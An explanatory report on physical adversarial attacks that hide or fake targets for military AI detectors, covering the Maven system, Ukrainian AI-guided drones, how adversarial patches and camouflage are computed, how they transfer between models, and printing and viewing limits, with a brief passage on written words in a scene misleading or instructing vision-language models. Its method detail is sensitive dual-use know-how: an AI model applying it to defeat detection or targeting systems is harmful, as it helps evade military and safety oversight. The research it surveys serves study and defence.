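# Physical-world evasion attacks on military perception that need no network access

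## How a machine picks out a target, and where a sensor-only attack enters

Military perception systems combine sensors, such as cameras and radars, with software that finds vehicles, people and equipment in their data. Much of that software relies on an object detector, a model that locates objects in an image and assigns each a class ("truck", "tank") and a confidence score. Engineers train the detector on labelled pictures instead of writing recognition rules by hand, and it can fail on a scene unlike the ones in its training set. An opponent can arrange such a scene on purpose with a printed pattern, a paint scheme or a dummy vehicle.

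A sensor-only attack is an attempt to make a perception system err by changing the scene it observes, without access to its networks, software or data. It is the physical form of an evasion attack, which makes a trained model err on an input at the time of use without changing the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counted more than 11,000 papers on attacking machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. Far fewer deal with military conditions. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of the risk to the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues complained that many proposed attacks have "questionable real-world relevance".

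### Detectors in service

The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software platform for intelligence and targeting, built by Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video for potential targets and mark each one with a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts review the labels. A user can then select a detection, compare the available means of striking it by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike in the same program. The case for automating the search rests on the volume of imagery. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery.

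Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that an agreement of 1 October gave every Marine Corps command access to the platform. He also cited officials who say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the campaign. That figure does not show how much the detectors contributed, because Maven merges many kinds of intelligence; US Central Command fed it from 179 data sources in 2024. Maven is also not typical of American practice. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), by the US technology-policy group SCSP, found that intelligence and defence organisations still "rely predominantly on human-centric workflows" to read imagery. The Pentagon has nonetheless committed to Maven for the long term. A memo of March 2026 made it a formal budget programme and moved its oversight to the Chief Digital and AI Office.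 Newsroom America reported in November that the department had since renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office.

In Ukraine the recognition software also runs on the weapon itself. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) described the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small drone whose onboard computer runs a neural network trained on combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. A pilot selects the target, and the computer steers the last 500 metres. In September 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry and Brave1, the state's defence-technology cluster, tested such guidance modules. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it in two of three attempts with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of seven makers passed, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1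 tested AI-guided drones*. The criteria in that account do not mention disguised vehicles or decoys. More than 200 Ukrainian firms make AI drones, according to the ministry's count in LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026).

### One truck, from light to decision

Suppose a drone passes over a truck at the edge of a field. The drone's camera receives sunlight reflected off the truck and its surroundings. The opponent has almost complete control over the truck's colour, texture, outline, shadow and position, and over the objects around it. A sensor-only attacker can intervene only at this stage. The attacker can anticipate how the equipment will process the light at each later step, but cannot change that processing.

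The lens focuses light on a grid of sensor elements, which record it as pixels. The amount of detail in the image depends on the ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 10 centimetres per pixel, an eight-metre truck is 80 pixels long. At 50 centimetres, it is 16 pixels long, and a printed panel one metre wide covers only two pixels. The opponent can print a bigger panel, but the drone's operator chooses the height, angle and time of day. Zhang and colleagues count this lack of control over viewpoint and scale among the attacker's main difficulties.

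Software then splits video into still frames, resizes them to the dimensions the detector accepts, and may adjust the contrast or cut a large image into tiles. Shrinking a frame blends neighbouring pixels, which can wash out fine marks. An attacker who expects this can compute a pattern that works over a range of sizes, usually without knowing the exact settings.

The detector comes next, and its behaviour depends on how it learned. In supervised learning, the usual method, people draw boxes around the objects in a large set of images and label each box. A training program repeatedly runs the model on these images, measures the gap between the model's boxes and the human ones with a formula called a loss function, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to narrow the gap. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a data set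 of 5 million labelled battlefield frames for this purpose, covering tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft.

A military analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described drone guidance as comparing the camera's picture with examples loaded beforehand. This is a fair description of the task, but a trained network stores numbers rather than the examples themselves. Those numbers respond to whatever went along with the label "truck" in the training images, perhaps the shape of a cab, a hard-edged shadow, or a road underneath. Nobody can list all of these features. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), an early policy paper from Harvard, attributed the weakness to this kind of learning, because the output may be arbitrary when a scene contains patterns outside the variation in the training data.

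For each image the detector proposes many boxes, each with a score, commonly between 0 and 1. The system reports a box only if its score *s* reaches a threshold *t* that the developers or operators have set:

*s* ≥ *t*

The score ranks candidates, and a score of 0.8 does not by itself mean an 80 percent chance that the object is a truck. With the threshold at 0.5, a truck that scores 0.82 appears on the screen. If a pattern on its roof lowers the score to 0.45, the truck drops out of the output, even though the detector still responded to it. The attacker only needs to get the score below the threshold, and a modest reduction is enough if the truck already scored near it, as a distant or half-covered truck may.

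A false negative is a real target that the system misses, and a false positive is something else that it reports as a target. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. In hypothetical footage of 100 trucks, the system might find 80 of them at a threshold of 0.5 and also report 10 rocks and sheds as targets. At 0.3, it might find 90 trucks but report 60 rocks and sheds. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine states that its system, which processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, detects 70 percent of all enemy targets, but the ministry gives no false alarm rate.

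Both errors occur even without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone in high desert, with no pattern attached to it yet. Their model, which was trained on a public set of overhead images and had no class for Jeeps, often labelled it a building. An attacker makes such errors more frequent or causes them where they are useful.

A tracker then links detections in successive frames into the path of a single object, so one missed frame matters little. Zhang and colleagues calculated that even a disguise with a 99 percent success rate would let a moving vehicle be detected once every 3.3 seconds, a figure consistent with video at about 30 frames per second. They thought this was enough to reconstruct the vehicle's path. But 3.3 seconds is an average. Because neighbouring frames look much alike, the detections would probably come in clusters with longer gaps between them,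 giving a tracker less useful data than the average suggests. The opponent can also break a track by ordinary means, by driving under trees or among similar vehicles.

A person or a weapon acts at the end of the chain. Zhang and colleagues construct a scenario in which people review the positive detections but have no time for most of the remaining footage. A decoy that fools the detector must therefore also fool a reviewer, but a truck that the detector misses may escape review. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine lists two common arrangements for armed drones: an operator acquires the target and the drone corrects its own course at the end, or the drone enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts on its mission logic. A hiding pattern should matter more in the second arrangement, because in the first the operator has already found the target and the software only has to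 keep tracking it.

### Patches, camouflage and decoys

An opponent may try to hide a real target by causing false negatives, or to deceive the defender with a false target by causing false positives. Zhang and colleagues point out that a flood of false alarms occupies the people who must check them, until the defender has to ignore the system. Their experiments covered only hiding.

The physical means fall into three families. An adversarial patch is a bounded printed pattern, computed to lower or change a model's output when it appears in the scene. Adversarial camouflage is a computed pattern that covers most or all of an object's surface, so that some of it is visible to the camera from any side. A decoy is an object or marking meant to pass for a real target, and it may involve no computation. Comiter recalls the inflatable tanks with which the Allies misled German reconnaissance before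 D-Day, when human analysts did the pattern-matching. A patch can suppress a true detection or produce a false one, and a paint scheme that makes a detector label a tank as a bus does both.

Sending false signals into a receiver, such as forged radar echoes, is electronic warfare. It differs from changing the scene a sensor observes.

### Evasion, poisoning, theft and intrusion

NIST sorts attacks on machine learning partly by the stage at which they occur. Evasion happens at deployment, after training has ended. The attacker changes the input but not the model, which still handles the next ordinary truck as before. In poisoning, an attacker who controls some of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code can build in a lasting error during training, such as a blind spot for any vehicle that carries a certain mark. In model theft, which NIST calls model extraction and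 classifies as a privacy attack, the attacker queries a model to learn how it is built. This doesn't itself make the model miss a truck, but a stolen copy makes evasion patterns easier to compute. Breaking into the computers that run the model is a separate kind of attack, which NIST leaves to traditional cybersecurity.

Evasion and poisoning are harder to separate when an army trains its models on footage from the front. Most of the Ukrainian data set comes from DELTA, the country's combat-management system, and the set grows as new footage arrives, so an opponent's disguised trucks may end up in the training data. If annotators miss them, the next model learns to miss them too, whereas correct labels make the disguise less effective.

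Comiter wrote in 2019 that evasion needs no "hacking" of the target. A former head of digital transformation at the CIA made the same point in The Cipher Brief, using the example of a hypothetical drone that mistakes specially marked enemy vehicles for civilian infrastructure. She added that the marking might be invisible to people. This is doubtful for an ordinary camera, because the marking has to survive the lens, the pixel grid and the resizing, and the patches that researchers print tend to be large and colourful. Because evasion needs no intrusion, definitions of cyber attack based on access or altered code fit it poorly.

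In laboratory work, the researcher often edits the image file and feeds it straight to the model. Zhang and colleagues refused to assume that a wartime opponent could do this. They argued that the opponent must first get into the defender's network to alter pixels between the sensor and the model, and that somebody with that access can also manipulate data quietly over a long period or launch more destructive attacks. They concluded that the realistic attacker has to change physical things, using stickers, paint or reflective surfaces. They are right that digital tampering requires a break-in, which network defenders already look for, while painting a roof involves no intrusion for them to detect. Digital tampering could still be useful, though, since an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed might well prefer altering a few pixels to crashing a server.

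### What the attacker knows

The chance of success also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully, including every internal number, and can calculate which changes to the picture would harm its performance most. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model and must train a substitute, compute the pattern on that, and hope that the pattern transfers, or also works on the real model. Most real opponents would fall somewhere between the two.

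Zhang and colleagues measured the difference on a small, deliberately simple network that correctly sorted 73 percent of pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection. A white-box attack cut its accuracy to 8 percent, below the 10 percent expected from random guessing among the ten classes. An attacker with the training data and the network's design, but not its internal numbers, cut it to 10 percent. Accuracy fell to 15 percent when the attacker had only the design, and to 16 percent with only the training data. The black-box attacker, who had neither, cut it to 18 percent, or 20 percent when the substitute learned from blurred pictures.

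In these results, secrecy lowered the attacker's success rate by about ten percentage points. The figures are a poor guide to attacks on a system looking for a truck in a field, because the researchers changed the image files directly and the network only had to name a picture, not find an object within it. The experiment is still relevant to Ukraine's choice to have many firms train on one shared data set, since a leak of that data would help an opponent against all their models at once. In the RAND test, such a leak added only two points to what the black-box attacker achieved with no inside knowledge, because the substitute model already produced most of the effect.

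## How an adversarial pattern is computed

The calculation is the same whether the attacker has a copy of the real detector or only a substitute. A program places a random pattern in pictures of the target, runs the model on them, works out how each colour in the pattern affects the detection score, and changes the colours slightly to lower it. It repeats these steps until the score stops falling. This is similar to training a model, except that the program adjusts part of the picture instead of the model's internal numbers.

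### The objective

Researchers call the quantity that the program minimises the objective, or loss. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, use a typical one. They attacked YOLOv3, a fast and widely used detector from 2018, which they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars, and they assumed that the attacker knew it fully. For each picture their program minimises

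*L*(*P*) = max *S*(*P*) + *δ* · NPS(*P*) + *γ* · TV(*P*)

Here *P* stands for the patch, meaning the colours of all its pixels, and *δ* and *γ* are fixed weights.

The term max *S*(*P*) is the highest objectness score in the picture. YOLOv3 gives every box it proposes an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object of any class. The car is still detected as long as one box passes the threshold, so the program lowers the score of whichever box is highest. Once that score has dropped below another box's, the program lowers that box's score instead.

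NPS is the non-printability score. A computer screen can show saturated colours that ink on paper cannot, so a pattern that depends on them loses them when printed. In the usual version, the program penalises each pixel according to how far its colour is from the nearest one on a list of printable colours. Woo and Lee gave this term a weight of 0.01 throughout.

TV, for total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For a single row of pixels it is

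TV(*P*) = |*p*₁ − *p*₂| + |*p*₂ − *p*₃| + …

and for a full image the sum also covers vertical neighbours. A speckled pattern has a high total variation, a pattern of large soft blotches a low one, and a plain sheet has none. Printers and cameras blur fine speckle, so the penalty steers the program towards shapes that they can reproduce. Its weight was 2.5, which says little next to the 0.01, since the two terms have different scales.

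A pattern computed for one picture would fit only that picture. The camera will see the real patch larger or smaller, turned, in sun or in shade, and the program has to allow for this in advance. It therefore draws a random view *v* at each step, transforms the patch accordingly, and minimises the average over all such views:

*L*(*P*) = E[max *S*(*P*, *v*)] + *δ* · NPS(*P*) + *γ* · TV(*P*)

E stands for the expectation, or average, and the technique is called expectation over transformation. Woo and Lee varied size, rotation, brightness and contrast. For some patches they also simulated weather, choosing at random from snow, rain, fog, autumn colours, brighter light, dimmer light and no change.

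### A detector small enough to work by hand

Take a detector that sees only a strip of five pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and computes the score

*s* = 0.2 + 0.5*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ − 0.4*x*₃ + 0.1*x*₄ + 0.5*x*₅

The detector responds to objects with bright ends and a dark middle. A plain grey truck, with every pixel at 0.5, scores 0.60, which is above the threshold of 0.50, so the detector reports it.

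The attacker lays a patch two pixels wide over pixels 2 and 3 and uses the number in front of each pixel to choose its color. Brightness raises the score in pixel 2 and lowers it in pixel 3, so the patch should be black over pixel 2 and white over pixel 3. The score is then 0.2 + 0.25 + 0 − 0.4 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.35, and the truck disappears from the output.

Now the patch shifts by one pixel, perhaps because the drone has moved, and covers pixels 3 and 4. The black half lies where white was needed, so the score rises to 0.85, well above that of a truck with no patch.

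If the attacker expects both positions equally often, the average score for a patch with brightness *p*₁ and *p*₂ is 0.75 − 0.15*p*₁ − 0.15*p*₂. Both coefficients are negative, so the patch that lowers the score most is white on both sides.

| Patch | Score over pixels 2 and 3 | Score over pixels 3 and 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Black and white | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
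| White and black | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| All white | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The white patch hides the truck in both positions, but by a smaller margin than the black-and-white patch does in the one position where it works. Averaging over views generally makes a patch somewhat weaker at each view than a patch computed for that view alone.

The smoothness penalty can have the same effect. The black-and-white patch has a total variation of 1 and the white patch has 0. If the patch never moves but the attacker gives this penalty a weight of 0.2, the objective is 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.55 for the black-and-white patch and 0.45 for the white one, so the program chooses white again.

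In a real network, each pixel's influence depends on all the other pixels, so the program has to recalculate after every small step and may settle on a pattern that is good but not the best. The best patch in the toy example was a plain white sheet, which could be designed without a computer. Real experiments have a similar problem, because part of a patch's effect may come from covering the vehicle rather than from the computed pattern.

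### What each term contributed

Woo and Lee checked for this by using random patterns of the same size and placement as controls. They measured detection quality by mean average precision, a combined score from 0 to 100 for finding and correctly boxing objects. They ran all of these tests in image files. The detector scored 56 without a patch, 20 with a random patch on the roof, and 6 with a computed patch there. The random patch thus produced 36 points of the 50-point drop. For this placement, the figures do not support Woo and Lee's claim that the drop comes mainly from the computed patterns. The claim fits better for two strips laid on the ground on either side of the car, where a random pattern lowered the score to 40 and a computed one lowered it to 11.

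Their other measure is the average percentage drop in the objectness score, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 counts as 75 percent. The computed roof patch lowered the score by 73 percent on average, and the random one by 29 percent. A frame of three strips around the car lowered it most, by 86 percent, compared with 21 percent for random strips.

Woo and Lee also varied the weight on smoothness for this frame of strips. With no penalty, the objectness score fell by only 33 percent. It fell by 81 percent at a weight of 1.0, 79 at 2.5, 73 at 5.5 and 47 at 40, by which point the strips were almost a single colour. Smoothness probably helped because the program designs each strip at 400 by 25 pixels and then shrinks it to fit beside a car in a small picture, where fine speckle blends into an even tone. Woo and Lee present smoothness as a concession to printing, which doesn't explain such a large gain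 in a test where nothing was printed. Strips of nearly uniform colour still did twice as well as random ones, so much of the effect seems to come from choosing the right colour.

Patches computed without simulated weather lowered the objectness score more, and Woo and Lee conclude that simulating weather is unnecessary. But patches computed with it lowered mean average precision further in all six comparisons, for instance to 4 instead of 6 on the roof. The conclusion looks premature, because an opponent who wants a vehicle to disappear from the output would care more about mean average precision.

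### From invisible changes to painted frigates

The idea began with classifiers, which assign a label to a whole picture. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. They altered pixels throughout the image file, which an attacker who can only change the physical object cannot do. In 2017 Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle whose pattern made a classifier label it a rifle. This work established expectation over transformation as the standard way to make a pattern work from different angles. Later that year Brown and colleagues used the same technique to compute the first adversarial patch, a colourful, plainly visible sticker that fools a classifier while covering only part of the scene.

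Invisible changes still work where an attacker can reach the image stream. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf computed a faint overlay in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO. The overlay changed no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. They trained it on footage of vehicles at 1,500 metres and applied it at other ranges between 1,000 and 4,500 metres, where it typically cut detection accuracy by more than 95 percent. This is not a sensor-only attack, because applying the overlay requires access to the camera or its output, and paint cannot reproduce such faint changes across an entire landscape.

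Researchers turned to object detectors at about the same time. Eykholt and colleagues, and then Chen and colleagues, made detectors misread stop signs by altering the pattern on the sign, and in 2019 Thys and colleagues computed a patch that hid people from surveillance cameras. Military laboratories soon took up the method. In 2020 den Hollander and colleagues at TNO tried patches against detectors that search aerial images. *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues, 2020) describes patterns that the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment computed to make frigates pass for civilian ships.

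### Covering the whole vehicle

A patch on the roof is of little use against a camera that looks from the side. Adversarial camouflage covers the whole surface, but the program can no longer simply paste a flat pattern into a photograph. It must calculate how a pattern wrapped around a solid object looks from every direction. Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, set out the usual steps. A mesh *H*, a net of small flat faces, describes the vehicle's shape. A texture *T*, a flat image that wraps around the mesh like paper around a box, holds the pattern. A renderer *R*, the kind of software that draws scenes in computer games, turns them into a picture for a given camera position and lighting *θ*:

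*X* = *R*((*H*, *T*), *θ*)

The program lays this picture over a background and runs the model on the result. To improve the pattern, it must trace the score back through the renderer to each spot on the texture, which ordinary renderers do not allow. According to *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), one early group trained a neural network to imitate the renderer, and another used a genetic algorithm to search by trial and selection. Later work has mostly used differentiable renderers, which make the tracing exact.

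Simulated vehicles and streets still look somewhat unlike real ones, so a pattern may exploit peculiarities of the simulator that no real camera will record. Lou and colleagues, who work on attacks against self-driving cars, try to narrow this gap by using photographs to rebuild a real scene as a large cloud of soft coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. Their first version used the standard form of the technique, in which a blob's colour may change with the viewing angle to help reproduce reflections. The calculation could therefore give the car one texture as seen from the left and another as seen from the right, which no single coat of paint can reproduce. The new version stores the surface colour separately from the light falling on it.

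Lou and colleagues also object to the averaging itself, because a good average can hide views in which the camouflage fails completely. Suppose the patch in the five-pixel example lies over pixels 2 and 3 in nine views out of ten. The black-and-white patch then averages 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.40 and beats the white patch at 0.45. Averaging therefore selects the black-and-white patch, even though the detector scores the truck at 0.85 in the remaining tenth of views. Lou and colleagues have their program search for the worst combinations of angle, distance and light and improve the camouflage for those. They report that their camouflage lowered average precision by about 6 percent more than the best rival method, in both simulation and physical trials. A drone that circles a target will eventually view it from the worst angle, so for military purposes this correction probably matters more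 than the modest gain in the average suggests.

The simulated views also limit where a pattern can be expected to work. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computed clothing patterns to hide people from drones. It simulated camera views from all around the body, but only at low elevations of 2 to 18 degrees, so the pattern was not trained for a drone directly overhead. Clothing computed with people shown at several sizes defeated the detector in 93 percent of simulated cases, compared with 59 percent without this variation.

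Strong patterns tend to look odd, so a soldier wearing one may evade the software but draw the attention of human observers. Xie and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to rate how natural various camouflaged cars looked, with higher scores meaning more natural. A pattern matched to the surroundings, with no attack in it, averaged 6.3, while an early full-surface attack pattern averaged 1.6. Several groups have therefore added terms to the objective that reward an ordinary appearance. Yan and colleagues penalise distance from a palette of military greens, yellows and greys. Xie and colleagues start from the background colours, penalise departures from them, and add a score for naturalness.

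In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the US Army Research Laboratory, do not use a simulator. They train an image generator to repaint the vehicle in a real photograph while keeping its shape. The first stage uses no detector, and the generator learns only to imitate either the immediate surroundings or something typical of the scene, such as the sky for an aircraft. They prefer the second option for vehicles that move, which would otherwise need repainting at every stop. In the next stage, the generator also learns to lower the score of a known detector. They report a fall of more than 38 percent in average precision. The method produces a photograph, so anyone who wants to paint a real truck from it has to work out the pattern for the sides that the photograph does not show.

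### What the attacker must know

Computing an adversarial pattern requires pictures of the target, some idea of how it will look on camera, and a model to run the calculation on. The model is the hardest to get. In the classifier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, keeping the model secret lowered the attacker's success rate by only about ten percentage points, but the conditions favoured an attacker who didn't know the model.

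The pictures measured only 32 by 32 pixels. Zhang and colleagues themselves suspect that the collection is so uniform that any model trained on it comes out much like any other. Their attacker could change every pixel, using the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*)

In this formula, ∇*L* gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases the model's error, and the method shifts every pixel by the same small amount *ε* in that direction. A patch changes far fewer pixels. The target network was also simple because the experiment required many training runs, and publicly available models classify the same pictures much more accurately. The attacker's supposed ignorance of the network's design was also mild. The study lists 64 hidden layers for the real network and 32 for the substitute, but a note describes a network of three layers, so the larger figures probably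 refer to the width of the layers. In that case, the attacker guessed the right kind of network but got its size wrong.

Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary and recommend that the Pentagon repeat the test on models in use. They did not repeat it on detectors, and they assumed an attacker with complete knowledge in all their trials with the Jeep, so they have no figure for an uninformed attack on a detector.

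An opponent can learn much of what is useful about a model without network access. Van Lier and colleagues list ways an opponent might obtain the full model. Some are ordinary cyber operations, such as theft by hacking or interception while several partners train a model together. Others involve an insider at a partner organisation, dismantling captured hardware, or the system's use of open-source models. Captured hardware deserves more attention now that recognition software runs on the weapon itself. A drone that comes down intact behind enemy lines may carry the whole trained model, and only encryption or self-erasure would keep the opponent from reading it out.

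Public models give an opponent a weaker form of knowledge that is much easier to obtain. Woo and Lee and the TNO group both started from a YOLOv3 model already trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and then adapted it to vehicles. Starting from a trained model is common because it greatly reduces the amount of labelled data needed. If a military developer does the same, the opponent can download the model the developer started from.

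Training pictures are also readily available. Woo and Lee adapted their detector with a public set of more than 25,000 overhead images. The TNO group used a public database of Soviet-designed equipment, including the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, filmed by day and night in visible light and infrared. Løkken and colleagues trained classifiers on 93,000 photographs from a website for ship enthusiasts.

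An opponent in the field usually cannot see the real system's output. An attacker on a commercial service can submit thousands of pictures and read the results. Against a military drone, the nearest equivalent is to put a painted truck in a field and see whether anything attacks it, and even then the result could have many causes. The pattern may therefore not be tested on the target model until it is used, so the attacker depends on transfer from other models.

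### Patterns that carry over to other models

Patterns can transfer because models trained for the same task on similar pictures rely on similar features. How well a pattern transfers depends heavily on the pair of models, as tests with the Norwegian frigates show. Løkken and colleagues marked an area on 500 photographs of frigates and trained a generator, a second neural network, to fill it with a pattern that made a classifier mistake the ship for a civilian one. They blended the pattern in at 90 percent opacity to imitate paint. They had also tried filling the same area with pieces of cruise-ship photographs and with a checkerboard, but neither fooled any of the classifiers, so covering part of the ship was not enough.

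One pattern, computed on a small network trained to tell frigates from cruise ships, fooled that network on five of six test images. It fooled a deeper network with the same training data on one of six, and did not affect networks trained on a wider range of military and civilian ships. Another pattern, oddly, seemed to mislead one network with different training data more than a network with the same design and training data as the one used to compute it. Løkken and colleagues call the results somewhat inconclusive, and six images per test are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

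They then trained a generator against four networks at once, with the more modest aim of reducing each network's confidence that the ship was military to below 25 percent. This extends the averaging from views to models. Each network misclassified at least two of the six frigates as civilian, but none misclassified all six. The test covered only the networks used in the calculation, so it shows that one pattern can weaken several known models, but not how it affects an unknown one.

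More recent figures are higher and just as uneven. Yan and colleagues computed clothing patterns on one detector and tested them, still in simulation, on seven others. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each detector missed the person.

| Detector | Pattern computed on Faster R-CNN | Pattern computed on YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93 | 54 |
| Mask R-CNN | 96 | 79 |
| FCOS | 96 | 68 |
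| RetinaNet | 90 | 58 |
| SSD | 78 | 57 |
| YOLOv8 | 66 | 67 |
| YOLOv9 | 56 | 14 |
| YOLOv3 | 40 | 25 |

The choice of substitute made a large difference. The pattern computed on YOLOv8 rarely defeated YOLOv9, its close relative, while the one computed on the older Faster R-CNN defeated it in more than half of the cases. An attacker who doesn't know the target model can't tell beforehand which row of the table applies. The figures for SSD probably overstate the attack, because every rival pattern in the comparison also made SSD miss a quarter or more of the people, which suggests that it detects people poorly in these images anyway. All eight detectors are public designs, and one trained on an army's own footage may resemble them less than they resemble each other.

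Patterns can transfer to closed commercial products. In *Got My "Invisibility" Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) combined several public face-detection models to find the areas they all rely on, then used the result to compute patches for the cheeks. They report that the patches defeated face detection on phones, a laptop and a surveillance camera whose software they had not seen. A face a short distance from a camera is a much easier subject than a vehicle far below a drone, but Fang and colleagues also report that their vehicle camouflage transferred to detectors not used to compute it.

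Xie and colleagues wanted GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model that accepts pictures and text, to judge how natural their patterns looked. Its internals are secret, so a program cannot trace a score back through it. They therefore had GPT-4o rate 5,000 images, trained an open network to imitate the ratings, and used that network in the objective instead. An attacker who could query a closed detector might build a substitute for it in the same way.

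### Detectors that take words

The detectors described so far choose from a fixed list of classes. An open-vocabulary detector takes the class as text, so an operator can type "truck with a crane" and get boxes around whatever matches. A vision-language model can describe a picture or answer questions about it in sentences. Both build on models trained on many captioned pictures. Such a model converts the typed words into one list of numbers and each part of the picture into another, then scores how well the two lists agree.

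In the five-pixel detector, the operator's words would now set the number that multiplies each pixel. A pattern computed against "truck" may work less well against "military vehicle", and the attacker does not know what the operator will type. The attacker can average over likely wordings, as over views, but this again weakens the pattern. But training such a model from scratch is expensive, and many systems share a few public image encoders, the part that turns a picture into numbers. A pattern that disturbs one of these encoders could affect every system that uses it, whatever words the operator types.

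In 2026 work on vehicles, Xie and colleagues computed their camouflage on DINOv2, a public encoder trained on general images, instead of on a detector. They shaped the pattern to draw the encoder's attention away from the car and into the background. Lou and colleagues, also in 2026, tested their camouflage on two large general-purpose vision models and present the result as evidence of transfer. Both groups focused on cars on streets, seen from heights and distances relevant to traffic, so their results may not hold for aerial surveillance.

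Models trained on captioned images have another weakness, which can be exploited without any computation. Writing in a photograph often matches the caption, so the model learns to treat a written word as evidence of the thing it names. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a note with the handwritten word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, an early model of this type, classified the apple as an iPod. The word "bus" on the roof of a truck might influence an open-vocabulary detector in a similar way. A vision-language model that follows written instructions could also mistake a sentence painted in the scene for an instruction.

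An attacker who uses words needs no copy of the model and no skill beyond lettering, but the letters have to be legible to the camera. A readable capital is about seven pixels tall, as on a dot-matrix display. At a ground sample distance of 10 centimetres, the letters would have to be 70 centimetres tall, which fits on a truck. At 50 centimetres, they would have to be 3.5 metres tall, which is more than the width of the truck's roof, and any analyst who looked at the image could read them too.

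## What survives printing, distance and viewing angle

After computing a pattern, an attacker must print it, attach it to a vehicle and wait for a camera to pass over it in daylight. Each step can make the pattern less effective. The digital-to-physical gap is the combined loss of effectiveness when a pattern is printed and photographed rather than pasted into an image file.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, built three causes of this gap into the calculation: the printer's range of colours, the size of the flat panel on the vehicle, and the detail a distant camera cannot record. They tested the decals on four detectors and seven segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The tests used 2,534 simulated aerial views of a box truck and two pickups. They counted an attack as successful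 when a model found the vehicle without the decal but missed it with the decal.

### Ink and panel size

Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 evenly spaced screen colours, scanned the sheet and compared the scan with the original file. On average, the printed colours were 46 percent less saturated. Half of them differed from the colour in the file by more than 14 units, on a scale where people can just notice a difference of about 1.

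They then computed two decals with identical settings, except that one could use the evenly spaced screen colours and the other only colours that the printer had produced. Over three runs of each, the printable decal did better against three of the six segmentation models with fixed classes, but worse against two of the four detectors and against the segmentation model that takes words as input. The choice of hues mattered more than their number or strength. Three palettes with the same number of colours and similar lightness and saturation gave success rates of 3.5, 11.3 and 13.6 percent against the same model. Limiting a decal to printable colours may therefore reduce its success only slightly, but the attacker has to measure the printer first so that the program evaluates the colours that will be printed.

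The flat panels on a vehicle limit the decal's size. A pattern that spans a truck's cab, its cargo bed and the gap between them can be pasted into a picture but can't be stuck on a real truck. Size matters because a decal meant to work on many vehicles acts mostly on the area it covers. Shrestha and colleagues measured this on SegFormer-B0, a small segmentation model that their simulated attacker knew fully. Their two-metre decal made the model lose 11 percent of the vehicle's pixels beneath the decal and 2 percent elsewhere.

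A decal computed for a single picture was far more powerful. With no limits on colour or detail, it made the model lose 47 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. An attacker in the field cannot use this method because it requires knowing the exact picture the drone will take. Illustrations of a small patch hiding a whole vehicle from a model are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state how many pictures the patch had to work on.

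Shrestha and colleagues computed a 1.2-metre decal with no constraints, then another with limits on detail, smoothness and ink that also had to resemble an ordinary cargo marking. Together, these constraints reduced the success rate from 4.2 to 0.1 percent.

### Angle, light and movement

A camera directly above a truck records the full area of a roof decal. As the camera moves away from the vertical, the decal appears shorter in one direction by the cosine of the angle, so it looks half as long at 60 degrees and about a third as long at 70. Against SegFormer-B0, the printable decal succeeded in 29 percent of views within 10 degrees of the vertical, 17 percent between 20 and 30 degrees, 4 percent between 40 and 50, and none beyond 60.

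Part of this decline occurs because Shrestha and colleagues computed the decal using only views within 8 degrees of the vertical. A pattern computed for slanted views as well should do better at those angles, though it would probably work less well from directly overhead. No roof decal can work when the camera is too low to see the roof.

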